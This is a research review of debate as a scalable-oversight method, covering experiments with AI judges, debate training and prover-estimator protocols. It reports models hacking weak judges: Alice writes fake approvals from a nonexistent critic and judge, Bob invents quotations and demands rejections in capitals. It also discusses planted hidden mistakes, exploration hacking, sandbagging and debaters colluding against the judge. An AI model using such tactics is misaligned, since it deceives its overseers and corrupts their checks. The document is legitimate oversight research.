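### Whether models convince themselves

Language models also become more confident of winning as they argue. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models, which privately estimated their chance of winning after each of their three speeches. The average estimate rose from 72.9 to 83.3 per cent, although the two sides' chances should average 50. When copies of the same model debated each other and were told that their chance was exactly 50 per cent, the average still rose from 50 to 57.1 per cent. But a model can expect to win without believing that its side is right.

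Another experiment seemed to show that models, like people, can persuade themselves by writing an argument. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and its later opinion of him shifted in the direction of the essay. *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that the opinion also shifted when the user supplied the essay. The model was responding to the text in its context, whoever had written it. In a debate, that text also includes the opponent's arguments, so there is no particular reason to expect the model's opinion to shift towards its assigned side.

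A model's stated beliefs can nevertheless change a great deal. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models from different families tried to convince each other about moral dilemmas and about whether to comply with unsafe requests. Afterwards, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 also debated in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, who measured beliefs only before the debates. They had picked questions on which its answers were stable, so its beliefs may have changed less often there. But some of the debaters that they counted as arguing against their beliefs may, by the last turn, have come to believe the side they were arguing.

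### The experiment that is missing

To test sincerity directly, researchers would have a believing and an unbelieving debater defend the same true answer before human judges. No published study appears to have done this. The existing experiments each lack something:

| | What differed | Could the debater's belief affect its arguments? | Who responded | Did the debated question have a right answer? |
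|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Whether the side matched the model's earlier answer | Yes | AI models | No |
| Nemeth and colleagues | What the group knew about the speaker's role and opinion | No, the script fixed them | People | No |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Whether earlier beliefs happened to fit a random side | Yes | People | No |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | Debate or a single consultant | Yes, but nobody measured it | People | Yes |

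Suppose engineers have established that a bridge is unsafe. When assigned no side, one model consistently says the bridge is unsafe and another consistently says it is safe. Both read the same inspection report, then defend "unsafe" against the same opponent in separate debates. The judges don't know which of the two models believes its case. Researchers would need many such questions, with each model holding the true belief on half of them, so that a difference in skill isn't mistaken for an effect of belief. They would also have to measure the models' beliefs again after the debates.

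Each model should then defend "safe" as well. If believing an answer makes a model more persuasive only when the answer is true, sincerity helps the judge. If the gain is the same for true and false answers, belief makes debaters more convincing whether or not they are right, and it helps the judge only when their beliefs are usually right. A model can also be more persuasive because it knows things that support its belief, and the shared inspection report would not completely remove that advantage. Researchers could reduce it by training two copies of one model to hold opposite beliefs, if they could show that the training changed what the copies believe and not just what they say.

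## Weaker AI models as judges

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use AI judges instead. A weaker model stands in for a person, and stronger models stand in for the AI systems that the person would have to supervise. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million calls to language models to compare four judges and six protocols on nine sets of questions.

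AI judges also matter as more than stand-ins for human judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes using the previous generation of a model to judge the next one during training as a natural way for AI development to proceed. A developer who does this needs to know how well the older model judges, whether or not it judges like a person.

Using a model in place of a human judge can mislead researchers. The model may have learned the answer in training, in which case it learns little from the debate. It may also make different mistakes than a person would. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* points out that AI judges share some human biases but not others. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, people judged debates more accurately than GPT-4-Turbo did.

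### Nine sets of questions

Kenton and colleagues used nine sets of questions. Three come with a text that only the debaters can read. Five have no hidden text and cover general knowledge, popular misconceptions, formal logic, school mathematics and graduate-level science. The ninth has college-level questions with images, which the judge can see too. Each set supplied 128 questions with two possible answers. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters for three rounds, and the judges were either the same model or weaker ones.

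Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all three types of task. But consultancy is a weak baseline, so comparing debate with the judge answering alone is more informative.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
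| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Debate helped most judges when the debaters had a text to quote from. But every judge did better when it could read the text itself, so the debates lost some of the useful information.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were the most informative. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger model to learn from. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 only a little or not at all. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is partly because companies train models to answer questions rather than judge debates, and they suggest training models as judges before testing them again.

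Most changes to the set-up made little difference. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and choosing the most persuasive of four drafts for each turn did not improve their accuracy. Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues think that a weak judge's reasoning may have displaced the debaters' better reasoning.

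They also checked whether stronger debaters lead to more accurate verdicts, as Khan and colleagues had found. They did when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but without a hidden text, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and judges' accuracy hardly changed. The earlier result may therefore depend partly on the judge needing information from the debaters.

### When the AI system picks its side

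A company would normally want to check the answer its model actually gives rather than an assigned one. Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied "open" consultancy, where the consultant defends its own answer, and "open" debate, where one debater defends its own answer and the other has to oppose it. They reused the existing sessions and measured how often the judge sided with whoever had defended the answer that Gemini Pro 1.5 gives when asked directly. The judge could not know which answer the model preferred, so it could not defer to the model.

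The model's own answer was right for 88 per cent of the questions with a hidden text, 84 per cent of those without one and 71 per cent of those with images. In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to accept the model's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but it also rejected more right ones.

Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. After consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong answers, which is 72 right and 18 wrong. After debate, it accepts 64 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The judge is right 74 times in both cases, but it accepts 8 fewer wrong answers after debate. In the study, open consultancy led to higher overall accuracy than open debate on questions with a hidden text. On the other questions,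 the two protocols were about equally accurate for the strongest judge, and open debate was less accurate for the weaker ones.

Questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 gets wrong are probably harder than average, so a weaker judge would make more mistakes on them under any protocol. But this doesn't explain why debate did better than consultancy on the same questions.

### A critic that may agree

In open debate, the opponent has to attack the model's answer even if it is right. Elasky and colleagues removed this requirement. In their protocol, a proposer writes a solution and a critic, played by the same model, decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue for their positions, and a weaker judge says whether the solution is right. The judge sees the whole problem and solution, so it lacks skill rather than information.

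The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which involve working out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. A computer can check the answers to both, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right. On their own, the debaters solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles, while the judges solved 12.5 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash) and 29 per cent (Claude Opus 4.5). On the programming problems, the debaters' lead was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

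The comparison was with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
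| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two differences are not. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mainly because the judge did better in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable.

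These gains are in macro-F1, not in accuracy. An F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For correct solutions, P is the share of solutions the judge approves that are correct, and R is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. The judge gets a similar score for identifying wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

This measure gives a low score to a judge that approves everything, but a judge can also score higher by becoming less one-sided without becoming more discerning. If 60 per cent of solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them scores 0.375 and one that tosses a coin scores about 0.495. The 12-point difference is nearly as large as the gains from debate, although neither judge can tell right from wrong.

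The verdicts make this explanation unlikely. In the three successful pairings, approvals of wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while rejections of right solutions stayed about the same. A judge that had merely become more random, or stricter overall, would have rejected many more right solutions.

Another objection is that a critic that may agree with the solution gives its own assessment instead of defending an assigned side. The experiment therefore shows how a judge can use an independent opinion, but not how the judge would handle a critic that attacks right answers in order to win. The judge and debaters in each pairing also came from the same company. They might miss the same errors, or the judge might find a related model's arguments unusually easy to follow, so the gains could be different with a judge from another company.

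### Checking a claim or taking it on trust

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, which is a stricter requirement than being better at solving the problems. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, solving between 60 and 74 per cent of the problems but scoring between 76 and 91 per cent as a checker. That was not enough in the two unsuccessful pairings, where the critics had almost nothing to offer because their judges could already check solutions about as well without help.

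The other condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims, not just summarise them as testimony. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes an example of each behaviour.

In one problem, a program must build a tree, a diagram in which a root branches out into further points. A point's size is the number of points in the part of the tree that starts there, including the point itself. The program is given the number of points n and a total s, and the sizes must add up to s. The proposer's program treated the task as impossible only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other points connect directly to the root. With three points, the root of this smallest tree has size 3 and the other two points have size 1, so the total is 5.

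Without a critic, the judge tried the program on the problem's sample cases, found that it passed, and approved it. With a critic, the judge was told the correct minimum and given a case where the program failed. The judge then worked out the minimum itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program. The critic had reduced the question to a small calculation, so the judge did not need to know how to solve the problem.

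In the other example, the proposer's program worked for every n from 1 upwards but failed for n = 0, as the critic pointed out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table that appeared to test this case but relied on a special rule for n = 0 that was not in the program. The judge confidently dismissed the objection, which it could have confirmed by following a few lines of code.

This distinction affects whether debaters have to be sincere. A judge that takes a critic's word gets the right answer only if the critic is honest and competent. If the judge tries n = 3 and s = 3 itself, the critic's motives matter much less, because the program fails on that input whoever suggested it.

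It is less clear how much the successful judges worked this way. Their scores were within 3 points of the critic's own, which we would expect if they checked its claims carefully, but also if they mostly copied its opinion. The table's figures for checking cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show what the judges did when a critic misled them.

Both unsuccessful pairings also failed both conditions, so the results can't show which condition matters more, or whether both just come with more capable models. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. They recommend testing both conditions on a small sample of problems with known answers before using debate.

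Elasky and colleagues' results may also help explain why step-by-step reasoning did not help the judges of 2024. They found that the least capable judges checked less often and made more mistakes when they did, so telling such a judge to reason for itself may make it less accurate.

### One critique or a longer debate

In the study by Elasky and colleagues, removing the rebuttals had almost no effect. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed with judges of the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate on the programming problems, so debate's advantage, at least on those problems, did not come only from more computation.

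Arcadia Alignment, a research group, obtained a more mixed result when it instead measured whether the solutions that win a judge's approval are right, which is closer to what matters in training. For each of 28 problems, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per problem. A weaker model then estimated how likely each solution was to be right after reading the exchange.

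The researchers used these estimates to imitate a proposer and a critic that both try to win. If J(a, c) is the judge's estimate for solution a after critique c, an ideal proposer picks the solution with the highest value of

min J(a, c)

where the minimum is over all critiques of that solution. In other words, it picks the solution that best survives its most damaging critique. The researchers used a milder version, in which each player makes a limited number of random draws from the pool and keeps the best one. With ten draws from 50 solutions, the proposer ends up with the judge's favourite about 18 per cent of the time.

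On the programming problems, when the judge saw no critique, choosing the solutions it rated highest raised its approval but lowered accuracy, a small-scale case of judge hacking. Adding a critique removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques was hardly better than using an ordinary one, so the benefit came from having a critic at all rather than from optimizing the critic to win.

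A round of rebuttals then raised accuracy further on the programming problems and on puzzles from an earlier version of ARC-AGI, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. For the proofs, giving the proposer extra time to think was more useful. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also found an extra round useful when the judge was especially weak. Rebuttals may therefore matter more when a proposer is trying to win than when a judge is labelling ordinary solutions.

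Arcadia Alignment's judges had to answer with a single word, without any reasoning, so they could not check a claim step by step. The critics could not reason privately either. They often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. The samples were also too small to rule out a modest benefit from stronger critics.

### A widening gap in ability

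Debate would have to keep working when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how success depends on this gap. It measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. It compared debate with three other games in which one model tries to defeat another's supervision, for example by hiding a malicious function in a program.

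At a gap of 400 rating points, where the stronger model would win about 91 per cent of direct comparisons, oversight succeeds an estimated 51.7 per cent of the time in debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent in the other games. Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who tosses a coin picks the right side half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Debate is less than 2 percentage points better than chance here, and its estimated success rate approaches 50 per cent as the gap grows.

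The estimates allow for bridging the gap in several steps, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one. But every step has to succeed. If there were two steps and each succeeded 72 per cent of the time, both would succeed only 52 per cent of the time.

The results behind these estimates are more encouraging. On three of the four question sets, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were not much better at misleading a judge. This makes sense because the same model argues both sides, so a stronger model also makes a stronger case for the truth. On the fourth set, capability made little difference in either role. Developers may therefore gain more from improving the judge than they lose from improving the debaters.

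Engels and colleagues calculated the 51.7 per cent figure from lines fitted to these results and did not test a chain of supervisors directly. They also prompted the models to play their roles, and assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other rather than cooperate to deceive the judge.

Another approach is to give the judge less to check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports that its mediation protocol, which reduces a dispute to a few points the judge can verify, improved judges' accuracy by 12.9 per cent on average. This fits the example of the tree, where the judge succeeded because it had one small thing to check.

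### What carries over to people

Both people and AI models usually judge more accurately after a debate than after listening to a consultant with an assigned answer. People probably need to check claims too. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people who tried to check GPT-4's answers were no more accurate than GPT-4. Researchers could test both of Elasky and colleagues' conditions on people by measuring how well each person judges solutions unaided and recording whether they try out the critic's examples. A person with no programming experience might fail to check even a simple, correct objection.

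Other results apply less well to human judges. Whether debate beats answering alone depends on what the judge already knows, and in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* people had more to learn than the larger models. The findings on step-by-step prompts and one-word verdicts apply only to models. People also get tired, lose interest and care about the outcome, which a study of AI judges can't measure.

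The gap in ability between judge and debaters is also different. Claude Opus 4.5 is one version behind Claude Opus 4.6, and the two models probably reason in similar ways. Kenton and colleagues say a key uncertainty is whether people could follow and accurately judge the arguments of a system far more capable than themselves. A developer who uses last year's model to judge this year's faces a smaller gap, and these experiments are direct evidence about that case, although their debaters had not been trained to win the judge's approval.

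## Training debaters to win

In most experiments so far, the debaters were told to win but were not trained on the results of their debates. A few hundred such debates will probably not include a rare trick that fools the judge, but debaters can discover the trick during training and learn to use it often. A protocol that works well with untrained debaters can therefore fail once they are trained to win.

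### Debaters who learned to quote

A 2023 attempt at Anthropic to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael of New York University got the first positive result, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. They had first trained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on people's verdicts from earlier experiments. Without this training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time.

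At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played out the debate from each one and recorded how confident the judge was at the end. They then trained the debater to prefer the speech that had worked better, without ever telling it which answer was right.

The fully trained model had a 67 per cent chance of beating an average opponent from different stages of training, compared with 31 per cent for the version at the start. When the trained model debated a copy of itself, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often than in debates between copies of the starting version (p < 10⁻⁶). Training also made consultants more persuasive, but it did not make the judge more accurate when listening to a consultant.

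The trained debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from the story, while the consultants seemed to quote fewer and mostly repeated themselves. Arnesen and colleagues also tried a second judge, GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. The two judges agreed almost perfectly on which debaters were most persuasive (a correlation of 0.98) but much less on which consultants were (0.51), apparently because the consultants had learned what convinces the particular judge used in training.

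Refutation contributed little to the result. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time after debates, and 75 per cent after reading speeches by two opposing consultants who never saw each other's arguments. The experimenters also assigned the sides, so the model was rewarded as much for defending a false answer well as for a true one, and could not learn to choose true answers.

### Alice, Bob and a weaker judge

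In August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind published a test of this kind of training, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One player, Alice, solves a competition mathematics problem, another, Bob, criticises her solution, and a judge decides whether her final answer is right. Alice and Bob are the same model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with different instructions. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays the same throughout training. It gives eight separate verdicts on each solution, and if six favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

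The judge alone solves about two thirds of the problems. Alice starts slightly below that and soon overtakes the judge, so for most of the training a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

For comparison, they trained Alice without Bob. Her rewards kept rising, but her accuracy soon peaked and then fell. One math problem she was given involved a boss who puts nine numbered letters on a pile, one at a time and in order, and a secretary who always types the top one. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders might she type the remaining letters in the afternoon? Alice assumed that letter 9 would be the first typed after lunch, and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it already.

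Alice then added a review of her own work to the solution. She wrote "Bob can't find flaws", although no Bob took part, and invented a judge who approved of every step. The real judge sided with her. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of Alice's solutions contained such impersonations. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent when she trained with Bob, 72.6 per cent when she trained without him, and 77.3 per cent when the team rewarded her directly for right answers. Adding Bob as a critic therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the other two results. The gain is small and comes from only a few runs (four with Bob, three without him and one with direct rewards). The team estimates a 99.87 per cent probability that debate really has a higher peak than training without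 Bob, but concedes that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

With Bob, accuracy levelled off after its peak instead of falling. This matters more than the peak itself because a developer who doesn't have the right answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training then.

The judge also stayed reliable for longer. The team measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

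MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right ones that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 63 of those and 12 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.53. If Alice then learns to persuade it to approve 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, her approvals rise from 75 to 96, but the MCC falls to 0.20. In training without Bob, rewards likewise rose while the MCC fell.

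The team tried two simpler remedies without a critic. Asking the judge which of two solutions was better led to faster hacking, and making Alice write her solution in short numbered steps lowered her accuracy.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. Alice's accuracy collapsed, which makes sense because a right answer earns her no more than a wrong one if Bob wins whatever she writes.

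The team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, and reduced Bob's reward if he wrote more. The results were similar with all three limits. In one debate with a 100-word limit, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers, and she gave a value that no positive numbers can produce. Bob pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge rightly rejected her answer.

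The 150-word limit restrained Bob, but he still used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject solutions for their supposedly catastrophic flaws. He also has a built-in advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to anticipate any critique he might make. The limit may also prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake to the judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, finding a less restrictive way to balance the game is essential.

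The critics behaved worse with a weaker judge. When the team stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to 50 words, Bob learned to bluff, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Once Alice could reply, her accuracy returned almost to the level she reached with the ordinary judge, but she too used capitals and accusations in her replies.

It is less clear whether the critic has to learn. Arcadia Alignment, which selected among ready-made arguments instead of training a model, found that an ordinary critique worked about as well as the most damaging of ten critiques. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, however, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice helped no more than having no critic. The results may differ because selection can only pick the best of 50 solutions to one problem, while a model in training can discover a trick that works on every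 problem. A critic that never learns can't adapt to such tricks, and the DeepMind team found that they carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does.

### Critics who condemn every solution

In a similar experiment, which the DeepMind paper discusses, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. The weaker of their two judges was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Qwen model's solutions became more accurate during training. With the weaker judge, accuracy rose more with a critic than without one, but less than when they trained the model on the right answers.

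But the judge became less reliable, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it often agreed with the solution in the first and then attacked it in the second, when nobody could reply.

Accuracy could still rise because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts only 10 per cent of right solutions and 2 per cent of wrong ones. Right solutions then receive a higher average reward, so the model learns to produce them. A judge whose verdicts are mostly wrong can therefore be useful in training, although it is too unreliable to trust for a single decision.

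The two teams explain the difference between their results differently. The DeepMind researchers point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge the solutions, so Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Wells and colleagues attribute the difference to the rules of their game, in which the critic gains only when the judge rejects a solution and also speaks last.

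The rules seem to be the more important cause. DeepMind's Bob had the same incentive and also spoke last in the main runs, and it too hacked the judge until the team limited its critiques to 150 words. The Qwen critic could write several times as much. But the experiments also differed in their models, judges and problems, and Wells and colleagues' published curves come from a single run of each version. A direct test would give the Qwen critic DeepMind's word limit.

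### Debaters with instructions to mislead

The DeepMind team also studied what happens when a model's instructions conflict with its reward. They told Alice to work out the right answer privately, then write a convincing solution with one subtle, hidden mistake and a wrong final answer. The judge had its usual instructions.

At first Alice followed the instruction to give wrong answers, though not always skilfully. One of her solutions included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Her accuracy started much lower than usual but climbed to a similar peak, and late in training her solutions looked just like those of an Alice with ordinary instructions. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way for her to win than fooling the judge.

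Alice also learned to ignore the instruction when she trained without Bob, because the judge was accurate enough that right answers received more reward. But without him she later started to hack the judge, as she had in the ordinary runs.

Reward also overrode an instruction to be honest. In most runs, Bob's prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions and mention only mistakes that change the answer. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and he ended up with the same habits as a Bob told to make the strongest case against Alice. For example, both would complain that a problem didn't say whether its numbers were real or complex.

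| Instruction | What earned the most reward | Behaviour late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: give a wrong answer and hide the mistake | Usually a right answer | Solved problems as if she had no such instruction |
| Bob: confirm right solutions and criticise only real mistakes | Getting every solution rejected | Rarely conceded, and raised trivial objections |
| Bob: attack right solutions and defend wrong ones | Getting every solution rejected | Kept inventing mistakes |

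The last row comes from runs with the weakened judge, in which both players had instructions to mislead. Unsurprisingly, Bob kept making up mistakes, since he gains whenever the judge rejects a correct solution. The judge believed many of these made-up mistakes and became less reliable, yet Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates where neither player had such instructions.

Alice had an incentive to give right answers because they won, and she did so whatever her instructions said. Bob had no such incentive, because he earned as much for getting a right solution rejected as for getting a wrong one rejected, and telling him to be sincere was not enough to make up for that.

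In their blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers accept that Bob may lie. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. The protocol still works as intended when he lies, because after training the developer keeps only Alice's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. The researchers are less happy with his use of capital letters and empty accusations, which they describe as apparent judge hacking.

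An instruction in a prompt is a mild form of misalignment. A model that learned to deceive people in earlier training might not stop so easily, and the team leaves testing this to future work. They also scored only Alice's final answers, so a right answer would count as a success even if its reasoning was bad or it served some other aim.

### A first attempt at prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, an estimator assigns probabilities to a prover's claims. This protocol has stronger theoretical guarantees. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say that a developer could tell from the prover's average reward whether training had succeeded. Guan and Hou (2026) were the first to train language models for prover-estimator debate, in *When Debate Fails*.

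They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about QuALITY stories. The prover had to divide the claim that an answer was right into smaller claims, and larger models decided whether those were true. The researchers trained the estimator to minimise

(y − p)²

where p is its probability for a claim, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

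Almost nothing improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 0.6, the prover's behaviour barely changed, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities were near 0.5.

Guan and Hou's experiments don't establish their conclusion that the failure is structural, meaning that the protocol rewards good strategies but ordinary training can't find them. The models were too weak to divide a claim into relevant parts, the debates were shallow, and the rewards were noisy. The estimator also learned from truth labels for the smaller claims, whereas the original protocol has the two players compete over a single reward and uses a human judgement only at the end. The experiments didn't include arguments with hidden flaws, so they don't show whether training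 would prevent obfuscated arguments. A better test will take a lot of computing time, since training even the model with 8 billion parameters for 120 rounds took four days.

### From winning debates to honest systems

Buhl and colleagues describe how a developer might argue that a system is safe because its debate training succeeded. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and hands over a paper, and then the developer resets the data centre. They use "honest" to mean only that the agent's answers are correct, so the argument does not require the agent to be sincere.

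Training debaters this way requires good human input. Buhl and colleagues imagine a complete debate, in which the debaters follow up every possible argument and a judge assesses every line of argument. This would take far too much work, but a real debate should reach the same verdict by following a single line. That helps only if the complete debate would arrive at the truth. Random mistakes by the judges should cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones will not. In practice a model would imitate the human judges, so it must also do that accurately.

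The training runs give this premise only limited support. DeepMind's judge stayed reliable on mathematics problems, but only while Bob had to be brief. In another experiment, the team rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not Alice was right. Bob improved slowly, although a version trained to assess the solutions directly learned to do so quite well. The model could evidently tell whether a solution was correct but had trouble convincing the judge.

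The second requirement is that obfuscated arguments don't win. UK AISI, where Buhl and colleagues work, hopes that prover-estimator debate will ensure this. However, that protocol doesn't stop debaters from giving a word different meanings in different claims, a trick that OpenAI's human debaters used in 2019. Cross-examination would expose this, and UK AISI hopes that somebody will combine the two protocols. None of the training runs tested whether debaters learn to use obfuscated arguments.

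The developer also needs evidence that the debaters explored enough strategies, because training can only reinforce what a model tries. If Bob knows a decisive counterargument but never uses it, training can't reward him for it, so he doesn't learn to use it. A model that deliberately holds back in this way to avoid being changed by training is exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want a guarantee that the debaters have not passed up strategies that would earn much more reward, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how to get one. One idea is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further, to see whether he can still reduce her reward.

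DeepMind's results bear on this indirectly. The team had Alice and Bob play against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. After about 40 per cent of the training, neither player was clearly improving, which suggests that training had settled, though not necessarily on the best strategies. Alice also stopped following her instruction to mislead, which is encouraging, though she was not trying to resist training. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that training removed deliberate underperformance more slowly when judges were weaker or debates longer, even though their debaters did not collude.

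One reader of UK AISI's proposal objected that this premise hides most of the problem. Suppose a model knows a password that people could check but could never guess. To guarantee that the model isn't holding anything back, the developer would need a way to make it reveal the password, and a method that worked for everything a model knows might be almost as hard to find as a solution to alignment. The reader thinks practical measures could work for models up to a certain level of ability, which is the case Buhl and colleagues have in mind.

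Finally, training has to continue after release. Debates assess everything the agent does, and the developer keeps retraining it on the verdicts so that its error rate doesn't rise when its work changes. A few mistakes are acceptable if sabotage would take many. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each 12-hour run, an average of 0.1 per cent are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the mistakes are independent, ten or more will occur in about one run in nine million. But the same average would allow ten bad actions in every tenth run, so the developer also has to show that the agent can't concentrate its mistakes in a few runs. As an extra precaution, the agent's paper has to survive several separate debates before anyone uses it.

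DeepMind's experiment supports one part of this premise. Alice's accuracy held up long after its peak when she had a critic, but further training made her worse when she didn't. She was solving the same kind of problem throughout, however, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the work changes. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong safety argument of this kind with current techniques.

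### Debaters who cooperate

The argument assumes that the debaters are trying to beat each other. Another reader of UK AISI's proposal imagined a dictator who controls three prisoners by making two of them debate while the third judges. The prisoners might decide that escaping together is worth more than winning. Two AI debaters could similarly decline to expose each other's lies, and the judge might join them.

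One of the authors replied that a debater who keeps quiet about a flaw gives up a reward. If the developer can show that other strategies would not earn the debaters much more, that is evidence that they aren't colluding. The author also worried that the judge might join in, which the proposal hardly addresses, but thought the same remedy could work in principle. The judge could also be a much weaker model, which might not be capable of colluding.

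The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the exploration guarantee that nobody yet knows how to provide.

In their post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind researchers instead propose to start debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude with its opponent, and to reward each debater from then on for exposing the other. They agree that models which are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. Starting early might stop collusion from developing, but it offers little protection if the model already wants to deceive the judge when debate training begins.
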